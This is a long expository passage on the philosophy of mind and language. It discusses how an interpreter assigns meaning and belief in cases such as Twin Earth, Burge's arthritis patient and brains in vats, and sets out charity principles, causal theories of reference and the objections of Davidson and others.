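Putnam could reply that people care about the hidden nature of some things. He argued that if we showed Archimedes that a lump of yellow metal behaved unlike all his other gold when he melted it, Archimedes would doubt that it was gold. If Oscar and his twin feel the same way about water, both care about its composition without knowing what it is. They would then have the same concern about different liquids, and it is hard to see what internal difference Farkas could point to. Whether ordinary speakers feel this way is partly an empirical question, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments on such cases have found that people's intuitions differ.

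### The traveller

Truth charity and reference charity agree about people who stay on their home planet. To see where they differ, suppose that Oscar goes to bed on Earth and wakes up on Twin Earth, in a village exactly like his own, and never finds out. He has six memories of home that he would express with the word "water", such as "I nearly drowned in the water of the millpond as a boy". These are true only if "water" stands for H2O. He also makes remarks such as "There's water in that puddle", which are now true only if the word stands for XYZ. The table leaves out beliefs that are true either way, such as the belief that water is wet.

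| | Memories of home | Remarks about what is in front of him | True if he means H2O | True if he means XYZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First evening | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Fourth day | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| End of the first week | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |

An interpreter who counts true beliefs, as Wilson's did, will conclude on the first evening that Oscar means H2O by "water", be unable to choose on the fourth day, and conclude by the end of the week that he means XYZ. The date of the change depends on things that seem irrelevant. It would come sooner in a rainy week, and if Oscar had forgotten four of his memories, there would have been a tie on the first evening. This method also makes his belief that he nearly drowned in water true at the start of the week and false by the end, although he remembers the same pond throughout.

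She could make all fifteen beliefs true by taking "water" to stand for both liquids. Oscar would then be wrong to think that water is all one kind, but in a simple count that is only one false belief. Like the translation of "es regnet" that covered sprinklers, this interpretation counts an understandable mistake as a true belief.

Jackman's weighted version of charity does better. If someone told Oscar on the first evening where he was and what the puddles contained, he would presumably answer that there was no water in them after all, and keep his memories of the millpond. His memories therefore outweigh his remarks, however many he makes that week. If he learned the truth after forty years of drinking XYZ, he might answer differently.

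With reference charity, the interpreter asks which liquid Oscar's use of "water" comes from. Gareth Evans held that a proper name refers to the dominant source of the information people associate with it, a view that Yang (2017) criticises in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*. If the same is true of "water", a hundred remarks about puddles on the first day would not change what the word refers to, because almost everything Oscar knows about water, such as that it freezes, rusts nails and puts out fires, still comes from H2O. After several decades, most of his information will come from XYZ, and the word will refer to XYZ instead. In between, it may refer to both liquids for a long time, much as "jade" refers to two different minerals.

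Philosophers who agree with Putnam about the twins disagree about the traveller. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that a sudden move wouldn't typically change someone's thoughts at once, while Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens hold that a person's present surroundings always determine what their thoughts are about. On the second view, Oscar seems to start thinking about XYZ as soon as he wakes up. That view makes his remarks about puddles true from the first morning, but it is hard to reconcile with his memory of the millpond, which contained no XYZ.

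Oscar can't help the interpreter date the change, because he doesn't notice it. Paul Boghossian used a case like this to argue that Putnam's view conflicts with the idea that we know what we are thinking without investigating our surroundings. Burge replied that when Oscar reflects that he is thinking about water, the reflection takes its content from the thought it is about, so he is right whichever liquid he is thinking about. On this view, Oscar can know what he is thinking now but still can't tell whether he used to think about something else.

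### The benefit of the doubt

Scientists can be in a position rather like the traveller's when their theories change but they keep using the same words. Niels Bohr's early theory of the atom gave electrons properties that nothing has, according to the quantum mechanics that replaced it. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend treated a theory's description of electrons as a definition of the word. On his view, if nothing fits the old theory's description, then "electron" in that theory referred to nothing.

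Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, answers with a principle he calls the benefit of the doubt, and notes that others have called it charity. It applies when people are mistaken about the facts and so explain a word with a description that nothing fits. We should assume that they would accept a reasonable correction, provided it is clear what the correction should be. There are particles with the charge and mass that Bohr attributed to electrons, one in each hydrogen atom, and their flow is the electric current in a wire. Bohr was therefore talking about these particles, though some of his beliefs about them were false. He apparently took the same view, since he kept using the word "electron" without explanation when he helped to develop quantum mechanics.

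Putnam treats Gregor Mendel's hereditary "factors" in the same way. Mendel knew nothing of molecular biology, but Putnam writes that the gene, as molecular biology describes it, "is certainly what he should have intended to talk about". He treats phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning things gave off, differently. The word didn't refer to anything, because nothing does enough of what phlogiston was supposed to do.

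This is reference charity with a condition. The interpreter must first check that Bohr's description is roughly true of the particles we call electrons, considering only the few beliefs that gave electrons their role in his theory.

Putnam wanted the principle because, without it, scientific terms might keep turning out to refer to nothing, and we would then have good grounds to expect the same of our own terms. *Theoretical terms and the principle of the benefit of doubt* (2000) argues that the principle lacks a justification and, as it stands, can't have one. Wanting to avoid a gloomy conclusion about science isn't evidence about what Bohr meant. Putnam's appeal to the corrections a speaker would accept is more promising, because it concerns the speaker. It is easier to apply to Bohr than to Mendel, because only Bohr lived to make the correction.

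### Charity or causes?

Charity may seem irrelevant here. On the causal theories of reference that Putnam, Kripke and Michael Devitt developed, "water" stands for H2O because people once applied it to samples of H2O and others picked the word up from them. What it stands for doesn't depend on whether Oscar's beliefs are true or reasonable. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. Apart from what he knew about their names, anything he believed of elms he might equally have believed of beeches, so an interpreter couldn't work out what he meant by "elm" by asking which tree made his beliefs true. His "elm" stood for elms because of his connection with people who knew the difference.

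However, what causes someone to use a word doesn't fully settle what the word names. If she points at a duck and says "duck", she is also pointing at a bird and an animal. Farkas quotes Barry Loewer and Georges Rey's answer that she has named whatever kind of thing she would go on to pick out with the word. But she will sometimes call a decoy a duck, and the interpreter has to decide whether that is a mistake or shows that the word covers decoys. As with the man under the air conditioner, the interpreter can decide only by judging what it would make sense for the speaker to think.

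The samples of water raise a similar question about what counts as the same liquid. Putnam held that this depends on people's interests. They usually care what a liquid is ultimately made of, but someone who only wants to put out a fire might call XYZ water. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that once Putnam allows this, his theory can't guarantee that scientists keep referring to the same thing when their beliefs change.

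Phlogiston is a problem for a purely causal theory too. Burning, in which things combine with oxygen, caused chemists to talk about phlogiston. If the cause were enough to determine what they were talking about, they would have been talking about oxygen all along. To explain why they weren't, we have to look at what they believed phlogiston did. Electrons are a further difficulty because nobody in Bohr's day could point to a sample of one. Putnam brought in the benefit of the doubt to extend his causal theory to terms like "electron".

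Koethe (1992), in *And they ain't outside the head either*, goes further, using a variant of Twin Earth to argue against causal theories altogether. On this view, a properly formulated principle of charity explains the intuitions that seemed to support them. *Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) offers a less drastic possibility by distinguishing a causal theory of reference from a causal constraint on it. One can accept that a word must have some causal connection with what it refers to, and still think that something else determines which of the connected things it refers to. For example, Oscar's idea of water might include the description "the liquid that I have been drinking and washing in". His twin would have the same description in mind, but it would pick out XYZ, because that is what he has been drinking and washing in.

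The elm example shows that a speaker may believe too little about a thing for his beliefs to settle what he is referring to. The duck and phlogiston examples show that there may be too many causes for causes alone to settle it, so an interpreter of Oscar probably needs to consider both beliefs and causes.

### Pierre and the city called Londres

In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis uses Kripke's story of Pierre to explain what he wants from an interpretation. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a city called Londres and comes to believe that it is pretty. We can report that Pierre believes that London is pretty. Lewis divides this report into a fact about Pierre's psychology, that he believes the city he has heard of as Londres is pretty, and a fact about the world, that this city is London. If Pierre had been psychologically the same but the city he had heard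 of had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty. The interpreter should still have assigned him the same beliefs as before.

The rest of Kripke's story shows why someone might want this. Pierre moves to an ugly part of London, learns English from his neighbours and concludes that London is not pretty. He doesn't realise that it is Londres, which he still thinks is pretty. By the ordinary standards for reporting belief, he believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, though he has made no logical error. On Lewis's version, he believes that the city he heard of as Londres is pretty and that the city he lives in isn't, and these beliefs are consistent. This version also explains why he might save up for a holiday in Londres while living in London.

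Lewis also applied his account to beliefs about oneself. He held that when a sentence such as "I am a fool" states what Karl believes, it expresses a property that Karl takes himself to have. We can treat Oscar and his twin in the same way. Each takes himself to live near a clear liquid that fills the lakes and quenches thirst, so they attribute the same property to themselves, and both are right.

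### Can anyone say what the twins share?

Jerry Fodor and McGinn argued that psychology needs narrow content, the part that Oscar's and his twin's beliefs share. When both men are thirsty and walk to the well, a psychologist would explain each man's behaviour in the same way, and the difference between H2O and XYZ would play no part in the explanation. Burge and others replied that psychologists can accept that causes inside the head matter and still have good reason to classify beliefs by what they are about. Oscar fetches H2O and his twin fetches XYZ, so someone interested in what they bring home might describe these as different actions.

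A common complaint about narrow content is that it is hard to state. We can't say that both men believe that water is wet, because our word "water" stands for H2O. Replacing "water" with "the clear liquid in the lakes" may not help, because Putnam thought that "liquid" is itself a natural-kind word, and that even "yellow", applied to things, depends on more than how they look. If every word is like "water" in this respect, any sentence we choose may describe Oscar's belief and misdescribe his twin's.

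Chalmers replies that not every word is like "water". He calls an expression Twin-Earthable if someone could use it to refer to one thing while a possible twin's matching use referred to another. He excludes uses where the reference depends on how other people use the word, since almost any word might otherwise pass the test. "Water" is Twin-Earthable but "zero" isn't, and Chalmers sees no good argument that "friend", "cause", "conscious" or "two" is, at least in its core uses. An interpreter could therefore try to describe what the twins share using words that aren't Twin-Earthable, perhaps as a belief about whatever causes certain experiences in them.

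Even these words can refer to different things when combined. Chalmers imagines two people, each the only conscious being in their own universe. Each uses "the only conscious being" to refer to themselves, so they refer to different people, though they mean the same by the phrase. The twins' shared belief would work similarly, with one description that fits H2O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Such a description would be a clumsy way to report that Oscar wants a drink. Lewis could accept this because he expected his interpreter's list of Karl's beliefs to look quite unlike ordinary reports. But the interpreter would still have a great deal to translate, and nobody has translated more than a few examples.

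Justin Fisher has a more radical objection, which Chalmers accepts in part. Fisher imagines a species whose brains need a pulse of cosmic rays every hundredth of a second to work, and which lives where such pulses arrive. Another species lives without the rays, and its brains work only in their absence. For a moment, a member of each species could have exactly the same physical brain state while one drove down a road and the other played the saxophone. It is hard to believe that they would be thinking the same thing. If they wouldn't be, then even the content of "and" or "zero" doesn't depend only on the state of the brain at that moment.

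Chalmers responds by requiring that duplicates also share their local dispositions, meaning roughly how one inner state tends to lead to the next. The driver and the saxophonist don't share these, because the pulses affect what each brain will do. Oscar and his twin do, because swapping H2O for XYZ doesn't change how one thought leads to another. On this revised view, surroundings can affect narrow content only by changing how the brain works.

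## The arthritis patient: the same brain in a different language community

Oscar and his twin have different liquids in their surroundings. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) described a three-step case in which even the physical surroundings match and only other people's use of a word differs.

In the first, a patient whom later writers call Bert has many beliefs about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that there are various kinds. He also thinks it has spread to his thigh. The doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is, by its dictionary definition, an inflammation of the joints. Bert is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

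In the second step, we imagine Bert's life with one difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Bert's counterpart Ernie. From birth until the moment he tells the doctor about his thigh, Ernie has the same diseases and pains as Bert, makes the same movements, and hears and utters the same sounds at the same times. He too picked up the word "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and never heard anything that bore on whether a thigh can have it. But the doctors, dictionary-makers and well-informed lay people in Ernie's community also use the word for various rheumatic ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh.

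The third step is to work out what Ernie believes. His word "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and he has no other word that does, so it is hard to see how he could have acquired the concept. Burge concludes that Ernie probably has no beliefs about arthritis, even when he is complaining about his fingers. Jackman calls what Ernie is thinking about "tharthritis". Ernie's belief that he has tharthritis in his thigh is true, whereas Bert's belief that he has arthritis there is false. The doctor's reply doesn't affect this because, as Burge notes, the patient might have died as soon as he had spoken.

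### Seven beliefs

Suppose Bert's father had inflamed joints and used the word "arthritis" as doctors do. The table shows which of Bert's beliefs are true if his word stands for arthritis and which if it stands for tharthritis.

| Bert's belief | If he means arthritis | If he means tharthritis |
|---|---|---|
| I have had arthritis in my fingers for years | true | true |
| Stiffening joints are a symptom of arthritis | true | true |
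| It is better to have arthritis than cancer of the liver | true | true |
| My father had arthritis | true | true |
| My arthritis has spread to my thigh | false | true |
| My doctor and I mean the same disease by "arthritis" | true | false |
| My father and I meant the same disease by "arthritis" | true | false |
| Beliefs that come out true | 6 | 5 |

Under shared-meaning charity, the interpreter credits Bert with the concept of arthritis used by the people around him, because he speaks their language. She therefore attributes to him one false belief about his thigh, without needing to count true beliefs. If she instead uses truth charity and considers only the first five beliefs, she should conclude that he means tharthritis, which makes all five true.

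The last two beliefs narrowly reverse this result. If Bert also thought that his arthritis had reached his calf, there would be a tie, which he could break by wondering what his sister means by "arthritis". Ernie is easier to interpret. All seven of his beliefs are true if he means tharthritis, but only the first four are true if he means arthritis, so the two principles agree about him.

With reference charity, the interpreter traces Bert's word back through the people he learned it from, who used it for inflamed joints, and concludes that he means arthritis. The principle of humanity doesn't settle whether he means arthritis or tharthritis, because someone whose thigh hurts much as his fingers do could just as naturally think that his tharthritis has spread as that his arthritis has. An interpreter following Lewis would give Bert and Ernie the same beliefs, as she did with Oscar and his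 twin.

### Why Bert accepts the correction

The main argument for crediting Bert with the public concept is how he responds to the doctor. If he had meant tharthritis, he could have replied that he was right about his thigh and had only used the wrong word. He would also have had less reason to ask what was wrong with his thigh, since he would still think it had the same trouble as his fingers, whatever doctors call it. Instead he treats the correction as news about his thigh. Jackman adds that people rely on shared meanings whenever they learn from one another. If Bert hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis, he comes to believe that they do. He would have no right to do this if he and the doctor meant different diseases.

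Ernie is just as willing to defer. If his doctor had told him that arthritis never affects the thigh, he too would have given up his belief. But he would defer to people who use the word differently, so the same willingness connects him to a different concept. This is how other people's usage could affect what Bert thinks before anybody corrects him.

Deferring to someone about the facts is different from deferring about what a word means. De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013), in *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, give the example of a student who learns about synecdoche from a teacher. The student believes the teacher, but the meaning of the student's word "synecdoche" depends on the definition given by the best experts in rhetoric, to whom the teacher also defers. Similarly, if a confused doctor told Bert that arthritis affects only the hands, Bert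 might well believe it, but his word "arthritis" would not come to mean a disease of the hands.

Bert might also defer to the doctor simply because it is convenient. In *Individualism and Interpretation*, Jackman reports a view, stated most explicitly by the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, that Bert changes what he means by "arthritis" when the doctor corrects him so that they can communicate more easily. Jackman accepts that the case for shared meanings would be much weaker if convenience were the whole explanation. An interpreter could look for evidence in what Bert says afterwards about his original remark. "I was wrong about my thigh" would suggest that he had meant arthritis, while "I put that badly" would suggest that he had meant something else. Burge's patient responds in the first way, but some real patients might not.

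### A concept of his own

Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal think that Bert has a different concept from his doctor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bach argues that Bert's odd inferences about his disease are evidence of this, and Crane argues that Bert and Ernie have the same beliefs because they are disposed to behave in the same ways. Burge had allowed that someone who partly misunderstands a word also has another concept that roughly captures his understanding. If Bert already has such a concept, Burge's critics see little reason to credit him with the public one as well.

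*Incorrect understanding and concept possession* finds Burge's own response to this objection unconvincing and offers another: no alternative concept matches the patient's incorrect understanding. It is hard to say what Bert's private concept would cover, since he has probably never considered whether a stiff neck or an aching jaw would count. "Tharthritis" sounds definite only because the experts in Ernie's community, whom Bert has never met, have settled what it includes. An interpreter who uses truth charity could invent many private concepts that make Bert's belief about his thigh true, and his beliefs might not favour any one of them.

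Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, points out that private concepts would also force us to reinterpret much of what people say. Most people apply some words slightly differently from their neighbours. Someone who calls an overstuffed armchair a sofa would have a private concept of a sofa, and we could no longer explain why she and her neighbour both went shopping by saying that they both wanted a sofa. Sawyer acknowledges that this counts against the opposing view but doesn't prove it wrong.

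Åsa Wikforss proposed a way to avoid private concepts without accepting Burge's conclusion. Doctors may one day discover that arthritis can also affect the ligaments, which would change their theory of the disease but not the meaning of its name. So Bert and Ernie may have the same concept, and their communities may just have different theories about the same disease. Sawyer replies that Burge is entitled to stipulate that, in Bert's community, the word correctly applies only to joints. Given that stipulation, a reader of the story can rule out that Bert is right, even though his neighbours might be unable to.

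Burge later gave an example in which nobody misunderstands a word. As Sawyer retells it, a man who knows what people say about sofas comes to suspect, wrongly, that they are really works of art or religious objects, and suggests reasonable ways to test this. His counterpart lives where the things that look like sofas really are works of art, and would collapse if anyone sat on them. The counterpart is right about these objects, but wrongly thinks that most people take them for furniture. This example avoids Wikforss's objection, but it loses the neatest feature of the arthritis case, which is that the two men's surroundings differ only in how people use the word. Here the objects differ too.

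Both sides rely on intuitions about what Bert thinks. Dierig (2025) writes in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* that most philosophers in the debate find the intuitions behind Burge's 1979 cases dubious. Dierig names Crane and Bach as examples but gives no survey.

### Davidson and the calcium deposits

Davidson found that Burge's argument applied to his own case. He had long thought that arthritis was an inflammation of the joints caused by calcium deposits, and didn't know that gout counted as arthritis. So when a doctor told him, wrongly, that he had gout, he didn't believe that he had arthritis. On Burge's view, Davidson's belief that gout is not a form of arthritis was false, but he would have had a different, true belief if other people had used the word "arthritis" only for inflammation caused by calcium deposits.

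To resist this, Davidson imagines that he thinks arthritis must come from calcium deposits, while his friend Arthur knows what arthritis is. Both tell Smith that Carl has arthritis. On Burge's view, they have expressed the same belief. But if Smith has to report Davidson's belief by telephone to a doctor who is trying to diagnose Carl, he should add what Davidson thinks causes arthritis. Davidson concludes that the simple report, without this addition, was not quite right. He realises that Burge could call the report correct but misleading, and objects that this overlooks how much the content of one belief depends on the content of others.

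Smith's addition seems to help Burge, however, because in it Smith attributes to Davidson a false belief about arthritis in the ordinary sense. If Davidson's word meant only inflammation from calcium deposits, he would be right that arthritis must come from them, and Smith ought to warn the doctor about Davidson's vocabulary instead. Davidson could reply that Smith is only using the most convenient words, since Davidson thinks we often take people at their word when little depends on it.

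Davidson's other objections don't depend on this example. He asks which group is supposed to set the standard for a speaker's words, and argues that we explain what people do much better by interpreting them as they intended. He accepts that we often hold people responsible for knowing what their words mean, but denies that this shows what they had in mind. For example, a court might hold a tenant to the dictionary meaning of "indemnify" even if he had no idea what he was signing. Davidson also distrusts thought experiments about what we would say in conditions that never arise. He thinks language is social in that a speaker who wants to be understood must give listeners the clues they need.

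### Does Bert know what he thinks?

Davidson also argues that Burge's view conflicts with first-person authority, the fact that people generally know what they think without needing evidence. Burge holds that people often believe things they only partly understand. Davidson infers that people would then often be wrong about what they believe.

Burge can answer as he did about Oscar, that a person's reflection on a thought takes its content from that thought. Davidson gives a very similar defence of his own view, on which the usual causes of a thought help to determine its content. He argues that these causes also determine the content of the thought we believe we have, so the two contents can't differ. If this argument works for causes, it is hard to see why it shouldn't work for a community's usage. *Self-Knowledge Failures and First Person Authority* argues that neither account of self-knowledge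 gives us a reason to think that outside influences on content undermine self-knowledge.

Bert can't correctly explain what would make his belief true. On Burge's view, he lacks first-person authority if it includes that ability, but has it if it requires only that he can't mistake one of his own thoughts for another.

Jackman tries to keep both the public meaning and the speaker's authority. To understand Bert, the interpreter has to see the world as he does while also knowing things he doesn't. She should therefore take his words to mean what he would decide they meant if he knew everything she knows. Bert gives up the belief about his thigh and keeps his assumption that he and the doctor are talking about the same disease, so the weighted form of truth charity also leads to the public concept. The interpreter can overrule Bert about what he means only by appealing to other commitments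 that matter more to him.

On this view, other people's usage counts only because Bert treats it as counting. Jackman contrasts him with someone who insists on calling stools "chairs" after hearing that nobody else does. It would be perverse to say that this person has false beliefs about chairs.

The view also allows Bert to mean different things by "arthritis" on different occasions. Jackman suggests that when Bert grumbles to his brother that cold weather makes his arthritis worse, he may mean the pain in his knuckles and thigh, whereas with his doctor he intends to follow expert usage. If so, Bert could tell his brother at breakfast that his arthritis had spread to his thigh and be right, then repeat the sentence to his doctor at noon and be wrong. Yet he would surely think he had said the same thing twice. An interpreter could avoid this result by attributing the public concept to him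 at breakfast too, since he would presumably accept the doctor's correction of what he told his brother.

Jackman also thinks Davidson was closer to Burge than he admitted. Davidson wrote that he would mean porcupines by "porcupine" even if he also applied the word to echidnas, spiny egg-laying mammals, because of where he learned it. He also accepted that experts can determine which trees most of us mean by "elm". But he denied that language has to work this way.

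### The other people in the evidence

An interpreter who knows everything about Bert's body, including every sound that has reached his ears, can't tell him from Ernie. If Burge is right, she also needs evidence about other people. That evidence can still be nonintentional. She could observe, for example, that doctors in Bert's community say "arthritis" when they examine swollen knuckles but not sore thighs, and that doctors in Ernie's community say it in both cases.

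Quine's translator would not have used such evidence to interpret her informant. Jackman notes that Quine explicitly excluded the contributions of "native kibitzers", bystanders who offer their own opinions, even if the informant would have relied on them. Kurt's interpreter noticed that he belonged to a community of German speakers, but she used this to generalise about when they all held a sentence true, not to decide when one speaker should defer to another.

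She also has to decide whose usage matters, since Bert's family might all use "arthritis" loosely while his doctor uses it strictly. Bert is disposed to accept correction from some people and not from others, which can help her decide whose usage to investigate. But she can't learn from facts about Bert how those people use the word. Somebody also has to connect "arthritis" with inflamed joints without deferring to anyone else's usage. Jackman quotes Davidson's remark that if everyone meant by "elm" whatever others mean by it, the word would have no reference.

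Burge did not think that adding facts about other people to the evidence would make radical interpretation possible. In *Other Bodies*, he rejects the idea that nonintentional facts about a person, considered apart from that person's surroundings and community, can account for what the person thinks. In a note, he also rejects the separate claim that nonintentional facts of any kind can account for what people think.

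## The brain in a vat: mostly true or mostly false beliefs

Ruth is a brain in a vat. A computer sends her the signals that an ordinary brain gets from the eyes, ears and skin, which it calculates by simulating a village in detail, including a body for Ruth. When her brain sends the signals that would turn an ordinary head to the left, the simulated head turns left and she gets the view from there. She has lived like this since before birth and has never noticed anything odd.

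Philosophers mostly use such brains to raise the sceptical question of how any of us could know that we aren't one. An interpreter asks instead what Ruth is thinking when she would say "There is a tree ahead". On the tree reading, she is thinking about trees, and she is wrong, because the only thing ahead of her is the side of the vat. On the computer reading, her word "tree" stands for the kind of computer state that normally gives her the experience of seeing a tree, and "ahead" stands for a relation between that state and the one that simulates her body. The computer is in such a state, so she is right.

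### Ten beliefs

The table shows scores for ten of Ruth's beliefs on an ordinary afternoon. The bird in the hedge is a simulated wren, which she saw in poor light.

| Ruth's belief | Tree reading | Computer reading |
|---|---|---|
| There is a tree ahead | false | true |
| The tree is taller than the church | false | true |
| I have two hands | false | true |
| It is raining on me | false | true |
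| There is milk in the jug | false | true |
| The path behind me leads to the river | false | true |
| I walked to the river yesterday | false | true |
| That bird in the hedge is a robin | false | false |
| Trees grow from seeds | true | true |
| Nobody designed the trees | true | false |
| Beliefs that come out true | 2 | 8 |

An interpreter who uses truth charity will choose the computer reading because it makes more of Ruth's beliefs true, and more beliefs about the village would only increase the difference. On this reading, Ruth can still make ordinary mistakes, such as taking a wren for a robin, and she is wrong about where her trees came from, since programmers designed them.

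An interpreter who only counts true beliefs can get a slightly higher count by taking Ruth to be talking about her own experiences. "Robin" would then stand for a certain look, which the bird did have, and nine of her beliefs would be true. This interpretation has the same fault as the translation of "es regnet" that covered sprinklers.

### Ruth and Hannah

With reference charity, the interpreter traces Ruth's word "tree" back to the computer she learned it from. This also favours the computer reading, but the history goes back further, because the programmers presumably modelled their trees on real ones. Siantonas imagines a simulation that contains exact copies of the books in the British Library. On this view, a brain that seemed to read a biography of the Duke of Wellington there could think about the real Wellington. If Ruth's church is a stone-for-stone copy of one in Devon, she can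 arguably think about the church in Devon. The interpreter has to decide which of several causes matters, as with the duck that was also a bird and an animal.

Hannah is easier to interpret. She lived an ordinary life until last night, when somebody removed her brain while she slept and connected it to the same computer. She got her word "tree" from real trees, so she is wrong when she seems to wake up in the village and thinks there is a tree ahead. Her memories of climbing trees as a girl are still true. She is in the same position as Oscar on his first evening on Twin Earth, and counting her true beliefs would cause the same trouble as counting his did.

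Shared-meaning charity gives the same result for Hannah, who speaks English and has the ordinary concept of a tree. For Ruth, the result depends on what the other villagers are. If they are brains connected to the same computer, they form a community, but the interpreter needs another principle to work out what that community means by "tree", as she did on Twin Earth. If the villagers are only parts of the program, the nearest thing Ruth has to a language community is the programmers, whose English she has in effect learned. Crediting her with their concept of a tree makes her mostly wrong.

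The principle of humanity can support either interpretation of Ruth. An interpreter who imagines having her experiences will expect to believe that there is a tree ahead, and will find the mistake easy to explain. But Grandy also looked for a causal connection. Paul had none with the man in the garden, and Ruth is connected with trees only through the programmers. As with Paul and his duplicate, the result depends on what counts as Ruth's position.

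### Davidson on massive error

Davidson accepted that charity has this consequence. In 1983 he wrote that "belief is in its nature veridical", meaning that nobody's beliefs about the world could be mostly false. If he was right, nobody is deceived in the way Ruth seems to be. But Pritchard (2013) points out in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism* that this wouldn't show that anybody knows very much, since people can have true beliefs without good enough reasons for them.

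Kurt's interpreter had to assume that he was mostly right about things in front of him. A sceptic can accept that this assumption was necessary and still suspect that she and Kurt were both wrong. In reply, Davidson imagined an omniscient interpreter, who knows everything about the world and about what would make a speaker assent to any sentence. If she uses the same method as Kurt's interpreter, she will find that the speaker mostly agrees with her. Since she is never wrong, the speaker must be mostly right.

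Few philosophers think the omniscient interpreter argument works. Pritchard reports the objection that an omniscient interpreter would not need charity, because people need it only when they don't know what is causing a speaker to say things. Ludwig objected in 1992 that the same reasoning could prove the opposite. If an "omnignorant" interpreter, who is wrong about nearly everything, could also interpret any speaker, and interpretation requires agreement, then most of our beliefs must be false. Davidson could reply that such an interpreter is impossible, but any good reason for saying so would already show that people can't be massively mistaken, so he would no longer need the omniscient interpreter.

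An objection by Michael Williams applies directly to Ruth. An omniscient interpreter would take her remarks to be about events in the computer, and would find them true. But Ruth doesn't think she is talking about a computer, so learning that her remarks had always been true of one would hardly reassure her that she had understood her situation.

By 1999 Davidson regretted having mentioned the omniscient interpreter and thought he could make his case better without her. Pritchard finds the real argument in what Davidson wrote about causes. In the simplest cases, a concept such as that of a tree gets its content from what people apply it to. They don't form the concept first and then find out what it applies to. Whatever systematically causes Ruth to think "There is a tree ahead" is therefore what she is thinking about. If nothing systematically causes the thought, it has no content and can't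 be mistaken. A sceptic needs thoughts with content to doubt anything, so on this argument nobody can coherently doubt everything at once.

Many things cause Ruth's thought, including an electrode, a change in the computer's memory and something a programmer once typed. Davidson used what he called triangulation to pick out the cause that a thought is about. Two people react to the same thing and to each other's reactions, and their thoughts are about whatever lies where the two lines of causes meet. If Ruth's neighbours are brains too, the lines meet at the simulated tree. But if she is alone, there is no second line, and Davidson's theory seems to imply that she has no thoughts.

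Jackman makes a more general point of this kind in *Davidson, Skepticism and the Pragmatics of Justification*. Even if nobody can have mostly false beliefs, it doesn't follow that we have mostly true ones, because something with no beliefs, such as a rock, doesn't have mostly false ones either.

### Two brains that agree

Ludwig, Barry Stroud and others have also objected that interpreters and speakers might share their mistakes, as Peter and Paul did with the balls of dust. *Radical interpretation, scepticism, and the possibility of shared error* (Thorpe, 2017) illustrates this with two brains wired together so that they have the same hallucination. Each takes the other to believe that she has hands and that it is sunny, and each agrees with those beliefs, though neither has hands.

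Thorpe thinks this misunderstands Davidson by assuming that an interpreter only has to attribute beliefs she agrees with. On Thorpe's reading, Davidson required her to attribute beliefs that are in fact mostly true, which she does by finding out what causes the speaker to assent to each sentence. The two brains are wrong about these causes, so they have misapplied the method and misinterpreted each other.

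Thorpe adds that requiring only that interpreters agree with the beliefs they attribute seems to lead to contradictions. A technician who can see the computer might interpret Ruth as having true beliefs about its states, while another brain might interpret her as having beliefs about hands and sunshine. Both interpreters would meet the requirement, so both interpretations would have to be correct.

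This is a good defence of Davidson's consistency. If Ruth believes whatever an interpreter with correct information would find that she believes, and that interpreter must find her mostly right, then she can't be mostly wrong. Thorpe doesn't try to show that Davidson's theory of belief is true, and the usual reaction to a brain in a vat is a reason to doubt it.

### McGinn's reductio

McGinn (1986) used that reaction as an argument in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*. If interpretation required charity, he argued, the traditional worries about whether there is an external world, or whether other people have minds, could not arise. They plainly do, so interpretation doesn't require charity.

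The paper extends McGinn's 1977 attack on charity, which concerned relational beliefs. A relational belief is about a particular thing, however badly the believer misconceives it. For example, Paul could be wrong about the job, drink and nationality of the man at the party and still have a belief about him. In 1986 McGinn argued that charity isn't needed for notional beliefs either, where what matters is which concepts someone has.

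Davidson would agree that his theory leaves no room for the sceptic's worry and conclude that the worry is confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains that the vat threatens my belief that it is sunny only if I would have the same belief in the vat. If a brain in the vat would believe something else, whether it is right doesn't bear on what I believe now. Anyone who thinks that surroundings affect content has a reason to doubt that the belief would stay the same. McGinn's argument therefore won't persuade someone who has already chosen the computer reading. It does show how much Davidson has to reject, since most people who hear about the vat think they understand the worry.

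McGinn's own interpreter begins with perceptual experience and then works out beliefs and meanings. Ruth has the experience of seeing a tree and trusts it, so she believes that there is a tree ahead. But this yields the tree reading only if her experience presents a tree rather than a state of the computer. Rival readings can arise for experiences as well as beliefs, as in Pautz's case of the black objects with red ones inside.

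Siantonas reports another of McGinn's arguments, that a brain like Ruth's has much the same neural structure as the brains of people with complicated belief systems. This makes it hard to accept that she has no beliefs. This difficulty is less of a problem for the computer reading, which gives her as many beliefs as anybody else.

### Putnam's argument from reference

In 1981 Putnam argued from reference, without using charity. He supposed that all conscious beings had always been brains in a vat, and that automatic machinery looked after them. On his view, a word can't refer to something unless its users have the right sort of causal connection with it. He used this to argue that we can rule out being such brains ourselves:

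1. If we had always been brains in a vat, our words "brain" and "vat" would have no suitable connection with the real brains and the real vat. They would stand for the simulated brains and vats in our experience.
2. In the simulation we would have bodies, and would not be brains in a vat. So "We are brains in a vat" would be false.
3. If we are not brains in a vat, the sentence is false anyway.
4. The sentence is therefore false whichever situation we are in.

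Putnam also suggested that such brains might have mostly true beliefs, because they would be thinking about processes in the computer. This claim is separate from the numbered argument, which concerns a single sentence and could succeed even if Ruth's other words referred to nothing and she had no true beliefs about her village.

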